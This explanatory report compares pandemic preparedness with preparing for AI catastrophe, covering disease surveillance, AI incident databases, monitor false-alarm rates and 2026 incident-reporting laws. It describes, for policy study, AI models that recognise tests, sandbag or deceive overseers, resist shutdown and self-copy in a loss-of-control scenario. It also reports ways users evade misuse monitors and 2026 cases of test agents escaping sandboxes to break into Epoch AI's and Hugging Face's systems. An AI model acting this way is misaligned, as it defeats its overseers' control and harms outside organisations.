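# Pandemic preparedness as a policy model for AI catastrophe risk

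## What pandemic preparedness is and how it came to be applied to AI

Pandemic preparedness is the work that governments, health agencies and laboratories do before a disease outbreak to detect it early and limit the harm. It includes laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar virus, staff who can trace a sick person's contacts, stockpiles, emergency plans, and rules that require states to tell each other what they have found. Since about 2023, researchers, officials and campaigners have proposed preparing for an AI catastrophe in similar ways, with early-warning systems, reporting duties, drills, an international agency and a treaty.

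Discussions of pandemic preparedness often refer to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, and to two international agreements. The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which states report dangerous health events to the WHO. The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a treaty on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. WHO member states adopted it at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025.

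### One epidemic through the emergency cycle

Emergency managers usually describe their work as a cycle. Prevention stops a hazard from arising, and preparedness builds the capacity to cope if one arises anyway. Detection, response and recovery follow when it does, and lessons from each stage inform the next round of prevention and preparedness. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda went through this cycle very differently during the Ebola epidemic that the DRC declared in May 2026 and that reached Uganda at the same time.

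Ebola outbreaks usually begin when the virus passes from an animal to a person, so prevention means keeping that from happening. A single crossing can lead to many infections. In Rwanda's 2024 outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, 66 people fell ill and 15 died. The first patient reported contact with a fruit bat, and eight identical viral genomes collected over the course of the outbreak pointed to a single crossing from animal to human, according to *Increasing Occurrence of Marburg Virus Outbreaks in Africa*.

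*Emerging Strategies and Progress in the Medical Management of Marburg Virus Disease* attributes Rwanda's ability to cope with its Marburg outbreak mainly to earlier investment in diagnosis, surveillance, contact tracing and infection control. Health workers there also received an experimental vaccine. Congo and Uganda had less to work with in 2026 because their outbreak was caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus that had no approved vaccine or treatment. Researchers were still testing several candidates in late August, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Announces End of Ebola Outbreak, Yet Regional Risks Remain* (2026).

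Congo detected the virus late. Response teams went to two health zones to investigate after reports that four health workers had died within four days, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May. By then it had probably been circulating for about two months, according to a WHO assessment reported by Chronicle.lu, a Luxembourg news site. Within days of the laboratory result, there were 600 suspected cases and 139 suspected deaths. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alarm under the IHR, that same weekend.

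Uganda confirmed its first imported case on the day Congo declared its outbreak. Health workers in Uganda traced contacts, isolated the sick and watched the border crossings. The final count was 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026). Fifteen of the 20 had caught the virus in Congo, and the other five were contacts or health workers linked to them. On 26 August, the day before Uganda's outbreak officially ended, Congo had 5,794 confirmed cases, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By 2 December, WHO was reporting 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths there, and the international emergency was still in force. Insecurity, poor transport and people's fear hampered responders in Congo, who were following up 79 to 84% of contacts each week against a target of 95%.

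The gap between Uganda and Congo suggests how much can depend on the days before and just after detection. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preparedness, because Uganda knew from the first day which virus to look for, while Congo had lost two months before anyone identified it.

Uganda's last Ebola patient left care on 16 July, and the authorities declared the outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. That is twice the longest known incubation period, so any missed chain of infection should have appeared by then. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Marburg outbreak in Rwanda declared over* describes the same count as the usual protocol. Uganda's recovery led directly into preparation for the next outbreak. On the day of the announcement, a news list beside WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026) reported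 that the WHO had donated a mobile laboratory to Uganda.

### AI catastrophe, misuse and loss of control

An AI catastrophe is an event caused or enabled by AI that harms people on the scale of a major disaster or worse. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) puts the lower bound at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which it notes is consistent with China's most severe tier of natural disaster and with a Californian AI law. The upper bound is human extinction. The emergency cycle fits the lower end of this range better, because a country can recover from a disaster that kills dozens or thousands of people and revise its plans, but nobody could do so after extinction.

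The literature focuses mainly on two routes to an AI catastrophe. In misuse, people use an AI system to do harm, for instance to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. In loss of control, people can no longer direct, correct or shut down the system. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines both routes through three scenarios written for the US government. Two concern misuse. In one, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model (the numerical parameters that make it work). In the other, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

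Wasil and colleagues describe a loss-of-control scenario in which an AI system speeds up a company's AI research about tenfold. Tests show that the system can recognise when someone is evaluating it and is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. Evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. The company deploys the system internally anyway, fearing that a less careful competitor will overtake it. Progress then accelerates until the resulting systems can copy themselves and resist shutdown. Wasil and colleagues chose their scenarios for plausibility and attach no probabilities to them.

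The distinction matters for the comparison with disease because existing public health systems could respond to only one of these risks. If someone used an AI model to make a pathogen and released it, the result would be an ordinary epidemic in most respects, and the laboratories and contact tracers described above would respond. Loss of control has no comparable responders. An AI system might also recognize that it is being tested, a difficulty that epidemiologists do not face even when a virus escapes a test. Some writers add accidents that fit neither description. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, mentions unexpected interactions that cascade across connected AI systems.

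### From a one-sentence statement to a national plan

The best-known early pairing of AI with pandemics is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics. No leader of Meta had signed.

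The sentence is about priority and proposes no form of governance. The press release goes a little further, with Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, saying that "pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and arguing for setting up institutions before AI risks caught the world off guard. But Hendrycks drew the example of successful cooperation between countries from nuclear war, and used pandemics mainly as a warning about being unprepared.

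Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, wrote about the institutions themselves in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, a 2024 article for the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Wasil started with a gap in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order directed agencies to develop evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but it did not specify how the government should respond to the results. If an evaluation showed that a new model could help develop novel weapons of mass destruction, Wasil wrote, officials would have to improvise in a hurry. It was also unclear which agency, if any, was responsible for handling loss of control.

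The article's model for filling the gap was the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in the White House after COVID-19. Wasil picked out five of its features:

- It has a remit over biological threats in general, so a danger that no other agency covers still belongs to someone.
- It clarifies which agency does what.
- It advises on cooperation with other countries.
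- It conducts drills. An AI drill might start from a whistleblower who reports a technique for getting a released model to develop a biological weapon, with little time before the technique spreads.
- It advises the President directly, which shortens the path from warning to decision.

The longer paper that Wasil wrote with colleagues the same year drew on counter-terrorism and cybersecurity as well as pandemics. It defined AI emergency preparedness as efforts to "predict, detect, or prevent" emergencies, so it counted prevention as part of preparedness. Zhang and colleagues go further. They compare AI emergencies to fires and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes, yet they call the building codes "emergency preparedness". This usage can mislead readers, who may mistake a plan for avoiding disasters for a plan for living with them, or the reverse.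 It is clearer to use "preparedness" for the capacity to detect an emergency and limit its harm, and "prevention at the source" for efforts to stop the hazard from arising.

In September 2024 an international group of AI experts, including the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang, called on governments to establish institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", as Zhang and colleagues recount. In February 2025 China's leadership issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, the first replacement since 2005. The official text, published by Xinhua as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, puts AI security at the end of a long list of things that officials must monitor for early signs of trouble. The list also includes earthquakes, infectious disease, food safety and abnormal movements in finance.

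The plan defines four classes of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order. It names infectious disease but does not list AI in any class. An AI emergency might still qualify as a cybersecurity incident, which the plan lists under accidents. Several accounts overstate the plan's treatment of AI. The Strategist says the plan lists AI security as a potential national disaster, and credits China with being the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. Zhang and colleagues write that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a social enterprise that follows Chinese AI policy, is more accurate. It reports that AI is among the risks to monitor, and that detailed measures for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of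 the day, had yet to appear.

China's plan covers every kind of emergency, with disease as one item among many, so it did not copy a pandemic model in particular. It does show that a major government asked its officials to watch routinely for danger from AI. Later documents have repeated that request without adding much detail. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds renewed calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in the planning documents of 2026, but the only concrete risks it finds named are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, none of which is a catastrophe in the sense above.

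### How far the likeness goes

The argument for applying pandemic preparedness to AI is that pandemics and AI catastrophes can both begin suddenly, cross borders, leave officials unsure what they face and allow little time to act.

The easiest similarity to accept between pandemics and AI risk is that both cross borders. Travellers brought most of Uganda's cases into the country, and anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them abroad in hours. It also seems right that time is short in both cases, at least in scenarios where dangerous knowledge is about to spread.

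Congo's epidemic looked sudden in May because nobody had recognised it in March. In the loss-of-control scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, warning signs also precede the crisis. Worrying test results accumulate, and some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact. If real AI cases resemble this one, much of their suddenness would come from a failure of detection, and better surveillance and reporting could give more time to respond.

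The comparison between pandemics and AI catastrophe is weakest on uncertainty. Nobody could have said when Ebola would return to Congo, but the country had already had sixteen outbreaks before the one in 2026. Doctors knew that the Bundibugyo strain kills around 40% of patients on average, and they knew its incubation period well enough to declare an outbreak over after 42 days without new cases. AI catastrophe has no such record. It has no equivalent of the 42-day threshold, and it is hard to see at present how anyone would calculate one.

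In the Georgetown article, Wasil concedes much of this and lists three differences. First, scientists understand biological agents far better than frontier AI systems, which are "black boxes" even to specialists, and many of the most worrying risks come from systems that did not yet exist when Wasil wrote. Second, AI threats are more varied. Every pandemic involves a biological agent, whereas AI emergencies might involve terrorists, foreign governments or a system beyond anyone's control, and a monitoring network built for one of these could miss the others. Third, dangerous biological research is regulated and takes place in verified facilities, while technology companies with a "move fast and break things" culture build the most powerful AI. Wasil concludes that AI would need its own strategies, but that coordination, advance planning and fast executive decisions would carry over.

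That conclusion leaves open which parts of the pandemic model transfer to AI: surveillance, reporting duties, the international alarm, plans and drills, a body like the WHO, or a treaty. The last of Wasil's differences raises a second question, which the article does not pursue. Ebola exists in bats without anyone choosing it, and health authorities have little choice but to plan for the day it reaches a person, whereas frontier AI exists because identifiable companies choose to build it, and they could choose not to or governments could stop them. Planning for an AI emergency might therefore weaken prevention if it leads the public and officials to see a catastrophe as inevitable and something they can only manage.

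## How disease surveillance works and what would play its part for AI

Surveillance is the part of preparedness that should shorten delays like the one in Congo in 2026. In public health, the word means continuously collecting and analysing data to trigger action, not spying on individuals. Health agencies use several methods at once because each misses things that another can catch.

### Cases, rumours, laboratories and sewage

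The most familiar method is to count cases. A health ministry issues a case definition, which lists the symptoms, exposures and test results that make someone a suspected or confirmed case. Clinics report the patients who fit it, and epidemiologists compare the totals with what they would expect for that place and season. Every clinic applies the same definition, so epidemiologists can compare a rise in one district with a rise in another. But clinics can only count what someone has already defined, and they have to wait for a laboratory to confirm cases.

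Scanning news and rumours is faster but messier. ProMED, which began as an email list in 1994, carries reports from doctors, scientists and local media, with comments from expert moderators. On 30 December 2019 it published a request for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The Canadian government's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) relies more on software, which gathers news articles in several languages. Analysts then pick out the ones worth pursuing. In November 2002 GPHIN picked up Chinese reports of a respiratory outbreak, months before the disease became known as SARS. These systems can't confirm an outbreak, but they can show health officials where to investigate.

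Influenza is too common for anyone to count every case, so health agencies rely on selected "sentinel" clinics, which swab some of their patients with flu-like illness. National laboratories test the swabs to identify the viruses. Because the laboratories know how many swabs they tested, they can track the share that was positive from week to week. The WHO's influenza network, which dates from 1952, links laboratories in more than 120 countries. These laboratories send samples to a few specialised centres, and twice a year the WHO uses the results to recommend strains for the next vaccines.

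Wastewater sampling can detect a virus even if nobody sees a doctor. Infected people shed some viruses in their stool, often without feeling ill, and one sample from a sewage works covers everybody upstream. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London sewage. The city had no cases of paralysis, but health authorities offered every child aged one to nine an extra vaccine dose. They had to offer it to all of them because sewage doesn't show who is infected.

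Countries combine these methods. Thailand's disease control department receives routine case data, laboratory results and reports of unusual events (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*). Staff verify an event before they activate the outbreak response.

### The 7-1-7 target

The non-profit Resolve to Save Lives developed a simple check on whether such systems work. Its 7-1-7 target allows seven days from the start of an outbreak to detect it, one day to notify public health authorities, and seven more to complete the first response. The WHO and the World Bank have adopted the target, according to Global Health NOW (2026).

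*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) defines the dates used to measure how quickly an outbreak is handled. The count starts on the day the first linked patient fell ill if the disease is new to an area, or when cases rise a set amount above the usual level if the disease is always present. The detection date is the day anyone first recorded the event in any system. The response is complete once officials have taken seven steps, which include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and setting up coordination. By that standard, Congo should have detected its 2026 Ebola outbreak within seven days, but it took closer to two months.

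Researchers have measured several countries against the target. The Cambodian figures below come from *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection*.

| Study | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Responded in 7 days | Met all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five countries, 2018–2022 (Bochner and colleagues) | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 (Watakulsin and colleagues) | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
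| Cambodia, January 2023–July 2025 (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection*) | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |

The five countries were Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials there chose which events to review, whereas Thailand assessed nearly all the infectious disease events that met its national criteria, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Resolve to Save Lives employs several of the five-country study's authors. None of the studies can include outbreaks that nobody noticed, which probably makes detection look better than it is. The studies measure speed but not how many epidemics it prevented.

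The reasons for delay are probably more useful for thinking about AI than the percentages. In the five countries, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers didn't suspect the disease, and what most often helped was that they did suspect it or knew the case definition. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports a similar pattern in South Sudan, where officials recorded what had helped detection in ten events and named well-trained health workers in eight of them. So detection depends heavily on people on the spot knowing what to look for. It also achieves little without the resources to respond. An analysis accompanying the 7-1-7 Alliance's *2026 Epidemics That Didn't Happen report* (2026) found that inadequate resources slowed the response in 30% of outbreaks.

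### AI incident databases

AI has very little routine case reporting. A few laws require some companies to report serious incidents, but most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the press.

Two databases collect press reports and fairly closely resemble the two rumour-scanning systems. The AI Incident Database, like ProMED, depends on contributors and human editors. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, like GPHIN, starts with an automated search of the news. Language models then sort the stories into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant items.

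*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that around May 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 14,530 incidents and hazards. By mid-November, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,828, and the OECD monitor listed about 18,935 entries.

Much of the tenfold gap comes from what each database counts. The OECD monitor's entries for 10 November 2026 include an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website, but also Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs, a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. The monitor can also count one event several times, because it may treat articles that appear more than four days apart as separate events. In epidemiological terms, the field lacks an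 agreed case definition.

Mengesha and colleagues propose to fix this by requiring analysts to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. Their worked example is the number of conversations per year in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages the harm or fails to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Counting entries would have been badly misleading, because some describe a single death and others a pattern across many users. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

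Many incidents never reach a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and report it. Then the people who run the database have to find the report and judge that it fits. If half the incidents that reached each of these six steps passed it, one in 64 would get through. Nobody knows the real proportions, but they clearly differ by type of harm. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can go viral and prompt a company statement, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never make the news.

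Other studies of the same databases describe similar biases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that the 1,901 incidents it covers over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependency, rarely produce an event anyone could report.

Editors' interests also affect which incidents get recorded. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, many of them about Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the editor had searched for older local stories there, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

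The hardest problem is that nobody has a good count of how often AI is used, so incident counts can't show whether a given use has become more dangerous. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, while the OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, and neither figure measures the risk per use. Press attention also distorts the trend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI raises the number of reports, while journalists lose interest in incidents as they become routine. It suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect.

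*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the press-based counts in the AI Incident Database against a better source, California's mandatory reports on self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars in the state must report collisions within ten days and declare the miles they drive. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers also used each series to judge which phase the risk was in, from no known cases through rapid growth to a steady background level. The two results agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

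Some of this mismatch arises because even a scraped bumper counts as a collision, and such minor damage seldom makes the news. Still, anyone relying on press reports alone would have known very little about the collisions. Press reports of self-driving incidents also came with an average delay of 170 days, though a few very late reports could account for much of that. Based on mileage figures, incidents per mile appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but the decline was not statistically significant.

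Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts who know an industry can still learn from the press reports. In their example, the reports show when two robotaxi companies, Waymo and Cruise, entered the Californian market and when Cruise left it. They were reading the reports in hindsight, though, and an independent panel working as events unfolded might have done worse. Sean McGregor, one of the co-authors criticising press-based counts, belongs to the organisation that runs the AI Incident Database, which itself collects press reports.

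Better denominators would have to come from the organisations that use AI. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with them to obtain audit data, and logging near misses, which are failures that someone catches before they do harm. Aviation has had a confidential system for reporting near misses for decades.

### Capability tests and monitoring of use

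Incident databases record harm that has already happened or nearly happened. AI's closest equivalent to a sentinel laboratory is a capability test that a developer repeats on its models. Google DeepMind's safety policy, for example, names capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company promises "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", which should signal that a model may reach one of those levels before the next round of tests. The threshold therefore has to be far enough below the danger level to allow for progress between rounds. If progress speeds up, the existing margin may be too small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy half marks for monitoring risk and recommended that the company track other indicators besides capabilities.

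Capability tests can give earlier warning than case counts, much as a laboratory can spot a worrying mutation in a flu virus before hospitals fill up. But they measure what a model could do and provide little evidence of whether anyone is using it that way, so developers also monitor how customers use their models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. Companies also publish figures on the accounts they ban. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes, these figures depend partly on how much a company invests in detection, so a rise may only reflect a greater effort to find misuse.

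*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, sets out a wider programme that it calls AI ecosystem monitoring. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, including people from developers, government institutes and universities. The programme has several strands:

- Outside authorities would have secure ways to learn how developers use their own most capable models internally.
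- Cloud providers and chips would supply information about who is using large amounts of computing power, where and for what.
- AI companies would look for malicious users, and for vulnerable users whom a chatbot might harm.
- Researchers would study patterns of use across many users, while preserving their privacy.
- Watermarks and similar techniques would help people trace where AI-generated content and AI models came from.

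Studying broad usage patterns comes closest to wastewater sampling, because it can reveal a trend without identifying anyone. Its coverage is much worse, because a developer's records include only its own customers, while a sewer serves almost everyone in a city. People can also download open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and run them on their own machines, where the original developer can't see how they are used. The Singapore Consensus puts these models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Monitoring cloud providers and chips could fill part of the gap, but the Consensus is a research agenda, and it acknowledges that determined adversaries can get around most of these methods.

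### Why most alarms would be false

Any monitor that searches for rare events in a large population will raise mostly false alarms, even if it is accurate. In a hypothetical example, a developer scans 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor flags 90% of the dangerous sessions (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

- Dangerous sessions flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
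- Harmless sessions flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Total alarms: 10,089, of which 90, or about 0.9%, are real

Ten dangerous sessions get through unnoticed. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the whole pile takes about 840 hours.

Catching more of the dangerous sessions would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alarms, so only 1% of its alarms would be real. Specificity matters far more, because nearly all the sessions are harmless. At a specificity of 99.99%, the false alarms fall to about 100, and nearly half of all alarms are real. The Singapore Consensus calls for ways to spot risky behaviour with few false positives.

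Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. One remedy is to test mainly people who have symptoms or have been near a patient. Similarly, a developer could monitor only sessions on topics such as advanced virology. If there are 10,000 such sessions and they include all 100 dangerous ones, the original monitor would raise 90 real alarms and 99 false ones.

The other remedy is to give everyone who tests positive a second, more careful test. That works well if the two tests make different mistakes. With AI misuse they may often make the same ones, because a user who disguises a request well enough to get past an automated monitor may get past a human reviewer too. Users can also spread a project over several accounts so that no single session looks alarming. And safety researchers who probe a model for weaknesses can look just like attackers, so an oversensitive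 monitor would hinder useful work.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. Reading 9,999 innocent conversations costs money and intrudes on privacy, but it may be justified if it stops a biological weapon. Automatically cutting off 9,999 innocent users, or alerting a government about each of them, would be much harder to justify.

### Company secrecy, test-aware models and missing early cases

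Governments have often concealed outbreaks, and rumour scanning is useful partly because patients, doctors and local reporters still talk about them. Far fewer people see the warning signs inside an AI company. The developer holds the test results and usage records, and may run its most capable models internally for some time before release. The Singapore Consensus says that in 2026 developers use such models across their organisations without external oversight, including to automate safety testing. A database that relies on the press will rarely pick up what happens before release.

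Several proposals would give governments more information about what happens inside AI companies. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, and auditors based at the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) uses bank regulation as its model. Developers would send structured reports on dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to specialists. The clearinghouse could notice a problem building up across several companies that no single company could see. Both schemes would address secrecy, but they depend on the companies' own tests being accurate.

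Those tests may mislead, because a model that recognises a test might perform below its real ability or hide a tendency to misbehave. Influenza laboratories have a mild version of this problem, since flu viruses sometimes mutate when technicians grow them in eggs, but the laboratories can sequence the patient's original sample to see what changed. AI evaluators have no equally reliable way to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The Singapore Consensus describes capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as a major practical challenge for safety testing.

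Surveillance also depends on early cases. Epidemics usually start small, and many diseases cause mild illness in most people, so health workers have a chance to notice a new pathogen and learn about it before it kills large numbers of people. AI misuse may offer similar chances, since failed or clumsy attempts can reveal what attackers are trying to do. It is less clear whether loss of control would. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to identify risks without historical precedent, given that incident databases are unrepresentative.

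Some recent incidents look like mild early cases. In October 2026, during safety tests run by the firm Trajectory Labs, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that had not approved the first of these events or been notified of it. The AI Incident Database has an entry on this because Epoch AI published its own account. That account doesn't name the models, since Epoch AI had not independently verified which ones were involved. Developers can learn a good deal from such cases about reckless agents that leave obvious traces, but less about a system that conceals its abilities until it can resist correction. A long quiet period would be weak evidence that no such system exists. Abraham and colleagues likewise caution that the lowest phase of their risk scale, "No Evidenced Occurrence", may only mean that nobody has detected or reported the harm.

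## Who must report an AI incident, to whom and how fast

The public knows about the Trajectory Labs incidents because Epoch AI chose to write about them. For many diseases, the law requires a report. In England, a doctor who suspects that a patient has measles, cholera or another disease on an official list must tell the local health protection team within three days, or by telephone within 24 hours if the case is urgent. The doctor must not wait for a test result. Doctors must also report an infection that isn't on the list if it could seriously harm other people, so the duty can cover new diseases. Laboratories must report separately, so a case that a doctor misses may still be reported.

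Many cases still go unreported, often because a doctor doesn't know that the disease must be reported, has no time, or assumes that the laboratory will do it. Governments have stronger reasons to stay silent. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. A government that expects to lose trade and tourism may wait and hope that an outbreak ends on its own.

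AI developers have a further reason not to report incidents, because doing so usually means disclosing a failure of their own model or safeguards. They are more like a laboratory reporting that a virus has escaped than a doctor reporting a patient's measles.

### The rules at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or have begun to. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

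- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as biological weapons or loss of control
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

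Only deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed, and deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count. Late amendments to the bill limited some triggers to cases of actual harm and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The legal research site Counsel Stack has the full text of the reporting section.

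New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same triggers but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Neither is in force yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. By then New York had cut the penalties to a tenth of their original size and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In Illinois the 72 hours start when a developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This standard is closer to a doctor's duty to report on suspicion.

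The table draws mainly on a comparison of the American and European rules by METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Rule | In force | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Top penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or safety agency in urgent cases | $1 million per violation |
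| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Department of Financial Services; suitable authority in urgent cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; suitable authority in urgent cases | Similar to California's |
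| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | November 2025 | Cybersecurity incident above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace, sector or police authorities | Set by other laws |

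The EU's AI Act makes reporting a legal duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, supplies the deadlines:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

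A developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the root cause, which California doesn't require. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

China has the shortest deadlines, but its measures apply to all cybersecurity incidents, and the duty to report falls mainly on whoever runs the affected network. If an AI model broke into a company, the measures would mainly bind the company. Zhang and colleagues describe separate, non-binding emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which China updated in September 2025. These sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues find that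 China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

The American state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By then eleven AI bills had cleared committee, one of them with a duty to report incidents, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding them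 generally takes an act of Congress. Even if Congress does not override SB 53, the law already allows California to let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict.

### The 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These cases are the first substantial test of the reporting rules.

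In the first incident, between June and July, agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

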